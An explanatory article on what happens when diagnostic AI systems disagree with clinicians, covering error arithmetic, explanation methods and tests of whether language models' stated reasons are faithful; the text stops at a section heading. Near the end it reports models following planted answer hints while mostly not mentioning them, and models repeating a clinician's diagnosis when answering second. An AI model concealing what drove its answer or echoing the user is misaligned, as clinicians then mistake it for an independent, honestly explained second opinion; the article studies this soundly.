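# Explaining and checking AI diagnoses that clinicians disagree with

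## What happens when a diagnostic system and a clinician disagree?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation for a particular patient. There are four main kinds. A rule-based system applies if-then rules written by people, such as a rule that triggers a warning when a doctor prescribes an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient with a peptic ulcer. A risk model uses measurements such as age, pulse and blood results to calculate the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. An image classifier is a neural network trained on thousands of labelled scans to label new ones. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes a case described in ordinary prose and lists possible diagnoses or comments on the clinician's plan.

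The clinician normally makes the final diagnosis. A disagreement arises when the system's leading diagnosis differs from the one the clinician holds or would have given alone. The clinician then has to decide whether to change their own diagnosis, usually before anyone knows the correct one. Explanation and verification might help. An explanation is anything presented with the system's conclusion to show why the system reached it or why the clinician should believe it. In verification, a person or a program checks that the conclusion is correct given stated data and rules. How much either can help depends on the cause of the disagreement and on how often the system and the clinician are each right.

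### A breathless patient

In a constructed case, a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with one swollen calf and no fever, after a recent long flight. The system reads the chest X-ray as clear, and its leading diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The clinician expects pneumonia, an infection of the lung.

Such clots commonly form in the veins of the legs or pelvis and travel to the lungs in the bloodstream, so a swollen calf may show where the clot began, and sitting still for hours is a risk factor. Pneumonia more often causes a fever and a shadow on the X-ray, though a patient can have it without either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) puts the death rate of embolism above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. Blood thinners treat an embolism but can cause bleeding,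 and they don't help if the patient has pneumonia instead. Antibiotics don't treat a clot. A CT scan with contrast dye usually shows whether a patient has an embolism, but a clinician has to suspect one before ordering the scan.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The listed findings favour embolism, but a competent clinician might still expect pneumonia, possibly because the clinician and the system have different data. The patient may have described a week of coughing that nobody entered in the record, or the flight may appear on a triage form that the clinician has not read. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that looks for coronary artery disease in stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound films of the heart at rest and under strain. The system had only the images, while the cardiologists also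 knew the patient's history. Agreement was less likely in patients with diabetes or known coronary disease, and cardiologists in a separate survey attributed disagreements mainly to the history that such systems lack. This explanation is plausible, but the comparisons took one patient characteristic at a time, and patients with several illnesses may simply be harder to diagnose.

The clinician and the system may also read the same data differently. For example, the system may classify a chest film as clear while the clinician sees a faint shadow at the base of one lung.

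The system and the clinician may also accept the same findings but apply different medical rules to them. For example, one might treat the absence of fever as strong evidence against pneumonia, while the other gives it little weight in an elderly patient. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) gives an example from prescribing. A clinician reviewed 73 cases that fixed safety rules had flagged. In 22 of them, the clinician thought the flagged problem needed no intervention, but found some other issue in 20 of those 22. The rules had worked as intended, but the clinician was applying a broader standard that included the patient's circumstances.

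The system or the clinician may also simply be wrong. A classifier can miss a shadow. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), language models can invent content, and their answers can shift when someone reorders the same clinical facts. Clinicians tire, and they give too much weight to diagnoses they have met recently, so a run of pneumonia cases earlier in the week could explain this diagnosis of pneumonia.

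These sources of disagreement call for different remedies. If one side lacks data, the other has to share it. If they read a film differently, it needs another look. If they apply different rules, they have to settle a medical question, which can arise even if neither side has made a mistake. At the bedside these cases all look alike, because the clinician sees only that the system's diagnosis differs from their own.

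### Four outcomes, and the difference between trust and reliance

Once a scan or the course of the illness has shown which of two possible diagnoses was correct, the disagreement falls into one of four categories.

| | Clinician follows the system | Clinician overrules the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Clinician's error corrected | Under-reliance |
| **System wrong** | Over-reliance | System's error stopped |

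Over-reliance, which many authors call automation bias, is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The clinician over-relies if the breathless patient has pneumonia and the clinician switches to blood thinners, and under-relies if the patient has an embolism and goes home with antibiotics. In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) calls over-reliance a "false conflict" error and under-reliance a "true conflict" error, and adds "false confirmation", in which the system confirms the clinician's mistake. The table omits this last error because the clinician and the system agree.

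Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by questionnaire or interview, while reliance is behaviour, which they measure by whether clinicians follow the advice. The cardiologists whom Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed wanted, on average, 65% to 69% confidence in their own diagnosis before they would disregard a contradicting system. The survey measured their trust, and their reliance in practice may differ. At the end of a long clinic, for example, a doctor may doubt a system but follow it anyway because checking takes time. Clinicians can rely on a system too much or too little for ordinary reasons. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly when they seldom fail, and Health Education England describes clinicians who ignore alerts after too many false ones.

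*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that nearly fill the table. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images alone and then, three months later, with a classifier's answer shown. Of the 1,300 first readings, 499 differed from the classifier's. On the second reading, the clinicians followed the classifier in 395 of these cases and were right in 379, leaving 16 errors. They overruled it in the other 104 and were right in only 33, leaving 71 errors. Overruling therefore led to more errors here than following, as one would expect with a classifier that was right on 95 of the 100 images. A weaker system could easily reverse the balance. The counts also don't match the table's cells exactly. There were three possible diagnoses, so the classifier may have been wrong too in some of the 71 errors. People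 also change their minds over three months for no particular reason, and 33 readings that were correct and already matched the classifier became wrong the second time.

### How often the clinician must settle it correctly

Suppose that there are two possible diagnoses, that the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the system in 85%, and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Multiplying gives four groups of cases:

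- both right: 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%
- only the system right: 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%
- only the clinician right: 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%
- both wrong: 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

The system and the clinician disagree in 17% + 12% = 29% of cases, and the system is right in 17/29, or 59%, of those. Both are right in 68% of cases, so an arbiter who always picked the right side in a disagreement would reach 68% + 29% = 97% accuracy. In the remaining 3%, both give the same wrong answer, so nothing prompts a second look.

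In practice, a clinician will settle only some of the disagreements correctly. If that fraction is *q*, the final accuracy is 68% + 29% × *q*. Tossing a coin (*q* = 0.5) gives 82.5%, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the system alone. To do better than always following the system, *q* has to exceed 59%. As far as accuracy goes, an explanation or a check is therefore worth having only if it gets the clinician above 59%. This requires the clinician to correct more system errors than they introduce by rejecting good advice.

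Comparing with the clinician alone would lower the bar to 12/29, or 41%. One could argue that this comparison is fair because no hospital would let the system decide by itself, but the standard is low. A clinician at 50% would meet it and still make the system's advice less accurate by intervening.

Whether overruling the system helps also depends on the reader's experience. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. When consultants and the system disagreed, the system was right in 174 of 319 readings, or 55%. For junior residents, it was right in 560 of 838, or 67%. The least experienced readers therefore needed the strongest evidence against the system before overruling it was likely to help.

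### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one. Keep the clinician at 80% and the system at 85%, and let the share of cases in which both are wrong vary:

| Both wrong | They disagree | System right when they disagree | Perfect arbiter reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 57% | 100% |
| 3% (independent) | 29% | 59% | 97% |
| 9% | 17% | 65% | 91% |
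| 15% | 5% | 100% | 85% |

As the system and the clinician share more errors, they disagree less often, and an arbiter must be more accurate to improve on the system and can improve on it by less. In the bottom row, the clinician makes every mistake the system makes, so overruling the system can only do harm, and even a perfect arbiter only matches it. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, warns of this danger and calls it false confirmation.

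Clinicians and language models can be expected to make some of the same errors, because ambiguous cases are hard for everyone and a model that has learned from medical text may have absorbed the habits that mislead doctors. The overlap increases when the model answers after the clinician. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. As evidence against overlap, they cite *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which compared physicians and language models on the same 2,133 written cases and found that a physician's errors differed more from a model's than one model's errors differed from another's.

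The Singapore mammograms suggest how large the overlap in errors can be. Consultants were about 84% accurate and the system about 85%, so if their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed in roughly 26% of readings. They disagreed in only 16%, which implies that both were wrong in about 7% of readings, roughly three times the share expected from independent errors. These counts appear to come from the session in which readers saw the system's output, so part of the overlap may be readers going along with it.

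A more extreme pattern appears in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which tested physicians and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. Before seeing the model's answers, most of the senior physicians had the right diagnosis in 23 cases. The model was right in those 23 and in 13 more, and both the model and the senior group missed the remaining four. As the bottom row of the table shows, the senior group's majority diagnosis could not have corrected the model in any case. Forty cases of rare disease are weak evidence for any general claim.

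Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to count the four groups on its own cases before it adopts a language model. They propose that the whole confidence interval for the both-wrong rate should fall below 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. This requires a large sample. In their worked example, with error rates of 9.5% and 7.5%, a pair with independent errors would pass in 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the true diagnosis in 20,000 cases.

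### How often disagreements occur

Recent figures run from about 3% to nearly half, largely because the settings differ so much.

| Setting | What the figure counts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CT for suspected embolism, US health system (Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues) | Scans in routine care, radiologist sees the output | 3.3% |
| Stress echocardiography, UK trial (Mahdavi and colleagues) | Patients in the trial arm with the system | 13% |
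| Mammography, Singapore (Goh and colleagues) | Readings of a set with 50% cancers | 16% for consultants, 19% for residents |
| Ear images, South Korea (Yi and colleagues) | First readings, before the output, of a set rich in disease | 25% for professors, 47% for junior residents |
| Prescribing rules, NHS primary care (*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*) | Flagged cases only | 30% |

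The radiologist and the system disagreed on 3.3% of all scans, but both found no clot in 88% of them. Among scans that at least one of them called positive, they disagreed on about 27%. In the echocardiography trial, the clinician and the system disagreed on 113 of the 151 patients (three quarters) whom at least one of them called positive. The system also rejected 222 of 854 patients' scans in that trial for poor image quality, which left the clinician without a second opinion for about a quarter of patients.

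Systems and clinicians also disagree about treatment. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of systems that advise hospital cancer boards, found that the system's recommendation differed from the board's first recommendation in 23.6% to 37.9% of cases.

The closest evidence on language models in everyday practice comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which studied a tool that marks the clinician's work red, yellow or green. Reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the final mark on the diagnosis was red, meaning the tool objected. They also found one in 20.5% of visits where the mark was green, meaning the tool showed no problem.

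Disagreement rates also change over time. In the US embolism data, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the system's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the system was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations, but agreement rates alone are not enough to tell them apart.

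## What can an explanation say about a diagnosis the clinician did not expect?

A clinician who expected a breathless patient to have pneumonia will want to know why the system diagnosed embolism instead. Philosophers call the outcome to be explained (embolism) the fact, and the alternative the person had in mind (pneumonia) the foil. A contrastive explanation addresses both. Most systems only list whatever counted towards their answer, without referring to the user's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unilateral explanation. For this patient, the list might begin with shortness of breath, which would be accurate but wouldn't help the clinician, because pneumonia causes it too.

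### What people want to know when an output surprises them

People are more likely to want an explanation when something surprises them. In a survey about household robots, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), each extra point on a scale of surprise multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV clinicians a mock-up of a system that estimates the risk of treatment failure. One of them said they would open the explanation only if the estimate differed from their own. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses and concluded that senior clinicians would look at explanations mainly when an alert diverged from their expectations or offered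 something new. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 9 of the 20 clinicians interviewed said a stated rationale would give them more confidence, especially when a suggestion was unfamiliar.

These are all things people said they wanted. Rahman and colleagues used only scenarios in which the alert was correct, and they recommend further research on plausible predictions that conflict with the clinician's reasoning.

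It is less clear what the explanation should contain. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, showed 181 people the output of a program that sorts texts into categories. Some explanations were factual (why this category) and others counterfactual (why this category instead of another). The researchers predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones would suit surprises, but the results supported only the first prediction. When the output was a surprise, neither kind seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual ones appeared to contain some of what people needed. In a follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people which explanation they would prefer. Most wanted none when the output matched their expectations. When it didn't, the result depended partly on how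 the researchers asked the question. Multiple-choice answers were scattered, while free-text answers leaned slightly towards an account of the program's internal workings.

Sorting texts is very different from diagnosis, but doctors are also inconsistent about explanations that rule out alternatives. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts often ruled out other diagnoses in the explanations they wrote, yet gave low scores to explanations of that kind. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people who judged software agents preferred contrastive explanations in two of six scenarios and full ones in another two.

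One possible reason for these mixed results is that a contrast helps only if it addresses the alternative the user has in mind, which people often leave unstated. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) describes two ways to identify that alternative, either asking the user or predicting it from a model of what the user knows. Buçinca and colleagues tried both with 628 people who had to recommend physical exercises. Explanations that contrasted the system's choice with a predicted human choice improved participants' own skill more than explanations of the system's choice alone, with no loss of accuracy. Asking participants for their choice first led to about the same learning and accuracy, but they felt less competent and less autonomous. Predicted alternatives did better than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, so the evidence that a contrast must address the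 right alternative is weak.

In a hospital, the simplest approach is to have the clinician enter a diagnosis first. But in the trial data that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model repeated the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. A system that needs the clinician's diagnosis as a foil for its explanation should therefore settle on its own diagnosis before it receives the clinician's.

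Some clinicians want an explanation to help them compare the AI's findings with their own more than they want it to justify the prediction. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy. Its developers first showed clinicians predictions without explanations to find out what they would ask. One clinician wanted to compare the prediction with her own judgement. The developers then worked on displays that let clinicians compare what the system had detected with what they had observed.

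### Feature attributions

A feature attribution scores each item in the patient's record by how much it contributed to the model's output. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a risk model puts the probability of embolism at 10% with neither finding, 30% with the swollen calf alone, 20% with the clear film alone and 70% with both. The calf adds 20 points if it is included first and 50 if it is included second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 35. The film adds 10 or 40, so it gets 25. Together, these shares account for the full rise from 10% to 70%. Ten findings can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually sample the orders or use shortcuts suited to the type of model. To leave a finding out, the programs typically replace its value with values from other patients.

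LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies that are more like the original record count for more in the fit. The weights in the sum are the explanation.

Both methods normally explain one score at a time, which makes them unilateral. A developer can get a contrast by applying SHAP to the difference between two scores. If shortness of breath adds 8 points to embolism and 9 to pneumonia, it shifts the difference by only 1 point, toward pneumonia. A clear chest X-ray that adds 25 points to embolism and takes 20 from pneumonia shifts it by 45 points toward embolism, so it ranks first in the explanation.

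Attributions are easy to misread as causes. Wu and colleagues showed clinicians a LIME display, and one clinician imagined a patient with a 67% risk of treatment failure, of which drug use made up 20%, missed medication 15% and homelessness 15%. The clinician would then ask a social worker to find housing. That may well be a good idea, but the display can't support it, because a LIME weight describes how the model's output changes with an input, and homelessness could be a proxy for something else in the data. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue similarly in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that attributions may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention takes a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism.

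Different explanation methods can also give different lists for the same output. Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians a correct alert with the top three factors from each of two methods. One method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, and the other left it out of its top three. The clinicians mostly didn't mind the difference, as long as the alert was accurate. In a disagreement, however, nobody yet knows whether the alert is accurate, and the clinician would be disputing a list that depends on which method the developer chose.

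### Heat maps

For images, the usual attribution is a coloured overlay. An image classifier computes grids of numbers on the way to its answer, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM, a common method, measures how much the score for a chosen diagnosis would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. It weights the grids accordingly, adds them up, discards negative values and stretches the result over the image. The grids are often only 7 by 7 cells, so one cell covers about 2% of the image and could be larger than a faint shadow.

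In the running case, a map for the system's own reading would be nearly useless, because a clear film has no abnormality to highlight. The clinician would learn more from a map for pneumonia, the label the classifier rejected. Colour at the base of the lung, where the clinician sees a shadow, would mean that the classifier had responded to the same spot but too weakly to change its answer. No colour there would mean that it had not responded to the shadow at all. Neither result would show whether the shadow is real. Many programs rescale the colours so that the strongest response looks red however weak it is, so the map should be shown with the pneumonia score.

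A heat map shows where the classifier responded, but not what it responded to. This may be why the 33 physicians surveyed in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) preferred a box around the suspicious area together with a written report. They rated that combination above the other forms of explanation for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability.

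### Similar past cases

A system can also show earlier patients who resemble this one. An image classifier converts each film into a long list of numbers and tends to classify films with similar lists the same way. The program measures how far the new film's list is from each stored film's list, then retrieves the closest films with their confirmed diagnoses. The same method works on patient records, where the display might show that 30 of the 40 most similar earlier patients turned out to have an embolism.

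*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) uses a variant that retrieves textbook examples of the system's proposed diagnosis and lets the clinician judge whether the new film matches them. This suits diseases with a characteristic appearance. Textbook examples of embolism would not help much here, because a plain chest film often looks normal in embolism. A better display for this disagreement would put the patient's film between several clear films and several showing the faint shadows of early pneumonia, so the clinician could look for the closer match.

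Examples let clinicians use their own trained judgement, which may be an advantage. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, example-based displays were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures, whereas attributions more often improved only their opinions. The reviewers call the evidence fragile. Retrieval can also miss relevant cases because similarity depends on what the record contains. If nobody recorded the patient's week of coughing, the most similar patients retrieved will be people without a cough.

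### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The program searches for the smallest such change, either by trying alterations one at a time or by using the model's sensitivity to each input to move towards the boundary between two diagnoses. For the breathless patient, it might report that the system would have ranked pneumonia first if the chest X-ray had shown an infiltrate, the white shadow that infected lung produces.

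When only two diagnoses are possible, a counterfactual comes close to answering "why embolism rather than pneumonia?". Buçinca and colleagues point out that when there are more, it may not answer that question. The smallest change that rules out embolism might lead to heart failure, which the clinician had not considered. The search therefore has to look for the smallest change that leads to pneumonia, so the system must again be given the foil, the diagnosis the clinician expected.

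Several counterfactuals usually exist for one patient, and some describe the model without helping the clinician. For example, a search might find that the system would have chosen pneumonia if the patient were six years old. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) mentions counterfactuals built only from features that people can act on, such as things a loan applicant could change. Nobody can change whether the patient took a flight, so in diagnosis the useful features are the ones a clinician can check again, such as the film or the temperature. The same paper warns that a counterfactual often holds for a single case while people generalise from it. A clinician who sees the film change the answer here might wrongly expect an infiltrate to produce "pneumonia" every time.

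### Likelihood ratios, finding by finding

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a finding is under one diagnosis as under another. Suppose the chest film is clear in five of every six patients with embolism and one of every six with pneumonia. A clear film then has a ratio of 5 for embolism over pneumonia. The remaining patients, one in six with embolism and five in six with pneumonia, have an infiltrate, so its ratio is 0.2.

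The calculation starts with the odds before the findings are considered and multiplies them by each finding's ratio. It assumes that the findings are independent within each diagnosis. For example, it assumes that pneumonia patients without a fever are no more likely than other pneumonia patients to have a clear chest X-ray. The numbers below are invented.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds of embolism to pneumonia |
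|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1:10 |
| Swollen calf | 4 | 0.4:1 |
| Recent long flight | 1.5 | 0.6:1 |
| No fever | 2 | 1.2:1 |
| Clear film | 5 | 6:1 |

If the patient has exactly one of these two diseases, odds of 6:1 mean an 86% (6/7) probability of embolism. If the clinician is right about the shadow, the last factor becomes 0.2 instead of 5, the odds fall to 0.24:1, and the probability of embolism falls to 19%. The disagreement is about the film, so the two sides should recheck it, perhaps with a radiologist.

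No other row matters as much. Embolism is still the more likely diagnosis if the clinician leaves out the flight (4:1), the temperature (3:1) or the calf (1.5:1). If the clinician can't decide whether the shadow is real and leaves out the film, the odds are 1.2:1, or 55%. A CT scan would be the obvious next step, and it might be worth ordering even at 19%, given how often untreated embolism kills.

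The table also helps locate the cause of a disagreement. If the clinician knows about a cough that the system doesn't, a row is missing. If they read the film differently, they dispute the finding in a row. If they disagree about what a normal temperature proves in an elderly patient, they dispute a ratio. The clinician may also start from different odds. The four ratios multiply to 60, so a clinician who accepts them all would have to think pneumonia is 60 times as common as the alternative among such patients to consider the two diagnoses equally likely.

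The calculation is weakest in treating the findings as independent. A mild or early pneumonia may cause neither a fever nor a visible shadow, so the normal temperature and the clear film are partly the same evidence. If a clear film multiplies the odds by only 2.5 once the clinician knows there is no fever, the final odds are 3:1, or 75%. The flight and the swollen calf also overlap, because long flights raise the risk of embolism largely by causing clots in the legs.

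Some systems calculate this way, so the table records their computation. For a neural network, someone has to estimate the ratios separately, using patient data. The table may then be a good argument for the diagnosis without describing how the network reached it.

### Written reasons from a language model

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word based on the case and the text so far. The user can ask for the reasoning before the diagnosis or for a justification after it. For the breathless patient, the model might write that a swollen calf after a long flight suggests a clot in the leg, that a clear chest X-ray and a normal temperature make pneumonia less likely, and that a CT scan would settle the diagnosis.

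A prose explanation can address the clinician's question directly, and the clinician can follow up, for example by asking whether the patient's week of coughing changes anything. But if the clinician asks only "why embolism?", the model still has to infer which alternative diagnosis they have in mind. According to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), earlier research had not examined how closely the alternatives that language models infer from such questions match those that people infer.

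Readers can't tell from a paragraph of medical reasoning whether it describes what produced the answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that the match between the two remains unclear. In the system that Buçinca and colleagues built, other components choose the recommendation, predict the human choice and work out where the two differ. The language model only puts those differences into sentences and adds some common knowledge. A diagnostic system could use a language model to put the likelihood-ratio table into sentences in the same way, and a clinician could then check every sentence against a row of the table.

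### When the surprise comes from the data

All of these forms can accurately describe a model that has learned a misleading pattern. The standard example dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers in the United States trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned readable if-then rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

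Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate. The researchers decided against using the project's most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned this pattern and others like it without anyone being able to see them.

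In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on pneumonia data. The model adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus terms for some pairs of variables, and a doctor can inspect every one. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as it had in earlier work the paper describes, but now the researchers could see the asthma term and could delete or redraw it without rebuilding the rest of the model.

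In this case the explanation exposed the problem because it conflicted with something doctors already knew. Doctors might miss a subtler artefact. Suppose the hospital's records list an embolism only where a CT scan found one, and doctors mostly order scans for patients who mention a flight. A model trained on those records would give too much weight to flights, but a clinician who saw "recent long flight" high on a list of reasons would find nothing odd, because long flights are a known risk factor.

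An unexpected output can also be right. Doctors have long known that Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' pain from the X-ray alone. Radiologists' standard severity grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to reflect something visible in the knee that the standard grades leave out, rather than a cause outside the knee, such as stress.

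Both models contradicted expert opinion, and an attribution or heat map could not have shown which to believe. Doctors could dismiss the asthma rule because they knew which patients had gone to intensive care. Pierson and colleagues could take the knee predictions seriously because they were able to compare them with the patients' own reports of pain.

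## Are the system's stated reasons its real ones, and do they hold when challenged?

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it reports what drove the system's output. Suppose a language model writes that a breathless patient probably has an embolism because of a swollen calf, and the clinician then finds that the swelling comes from an old injury. If the explanation was faithful, the model should now rate embolism as less likely. If the output came from something else, such as a triage note that mentioned a clot, the diagnosis never depended on the reason the clinician refuted.

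A language model's explanation can be plausible without being faithful because the model learns from text, including many examples of doctors justifying diagnoses. It learns what a good justification looks like, but the justification it gives need not match the calculation behind its answer. Attributions and heat maps can be unfaithful because they compress a large calculation into a few scores or colours.

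Stated reasons can also be medically wrong, which is a separate fault. In a 2025 study of rheumatoid arthritis, Maharana and colleagues found correct predictions with wrong reasoning. *Large Language Models in Medical Term Classification and Unexpected Misalignment* (2023) describes the reverse in a test where GPT-4 gave yes-or-no answers with reasons. The reasons given for a "yes" often implied "no", and changing the answers to fit the reasons made them more accurate. A clinician therefore can't safely judge a diagnosis by the quality of its explanation. Neither finding settles whether the stated reasons were the system's real ones, since a model could accurately report a mistaken rule. Finding out what drove an output requires changing the input and seeing what happens.

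### Deleting the evidence

The simplest test is to remove a finding that the explanation cites and run the model again. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. When the researchers blanked out these quoted passages one at a time, only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

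*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The answer changed after 23% of removals overall, with rates from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

These figures may understate how many of the stated reasons mattered, because deleting one clue at a time can miss a reason that affected the answer. Suppose a risk model starts at a 10% probability of embolism, adds 50 points if the patient has a swollen calf, a recent long flight or both, and adds 20 points for a clear chest film. The breathless patient has all three and scores 80%. Deleting either the calf or the flight leaves the score at 80%, because the other still adds the 50 points. Deleting both cuts it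 to 30%. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so the same thing probably happens there. Afolabi and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their method gives only a lower bound.

Other flaws push the figures up. When Bolla and colleagues asked the models each unaltered question ten times, the models answered consistently in only 73% to 96% of runs, so some of the changes after a deletion may be due to chance. Some of the deleted concepts also weren't findings in the patient. In the paper's worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, one deleted concept is the syndrome that the model had inferred.

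Bolla and colleagues also found that deletions changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of right ones. They suspect that models often reach right answers by a shortcut and add the clinical reasons afterwards. The same data also fit a more ordinary explanation. Easy questions contain more clues than the model needs, while on hard questions it is close to guessing, so any change can alter its answer. Afolabi and colleagues report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and also see this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

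A tester can also change the wording but keep the clinical findings the same. Bolla and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question. MedGemma, a model trained on medical text, kept its answer in 90% of the rephrased versions, but OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, did so in only 49%. When a paraphrase changes the diagnosis, the wording has influenced it, and the system's stated medical reasons are unlikely to include that influence.

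Both studies used multiple-choice questions, but a clinician would usually get a list of diagnoses in free text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends extending the deletion test to such lists.

### Planting a cue

Another test is to add something to the input that shouldn't decide the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the addition. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each of their 100 questions, saying which option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but mentioning it did not make Claude any less likely to follow it.

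A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three solved examples in which the answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different answer. The models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

A blunt hint is arguably close to an instruction, and Afolabi and colleagues concede that models trained to follow instructions may be expected to comply. In a hospital, the model's failure to mention the hint is more worrying than its compliance. If a referral letter says "probable pneumonia" and the model returns pneumonia with textbook reasons, the clinician may mistake this for an independent second opinion when the model has only repeated the letter's diagnosis.

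Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. When given more computation, the models mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. These results come from general reasoning tasks, but they weaken any claim that omitting a hint proves the rest of the reasoning false. Space limits alone don't explain the medical results, however, since Afolabi and colleagues capped the length of Claude's answers and Claude still mentioned the hint most. An incomplete explanation would also mislead the clinician with the referral letter, because it omits the influence they need to know about.

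A different approach is to alter the model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake in one step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. This works only for reasoning written before the answer, since a justification written afterwards can't have influenced it.

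### When two explanations name different causes

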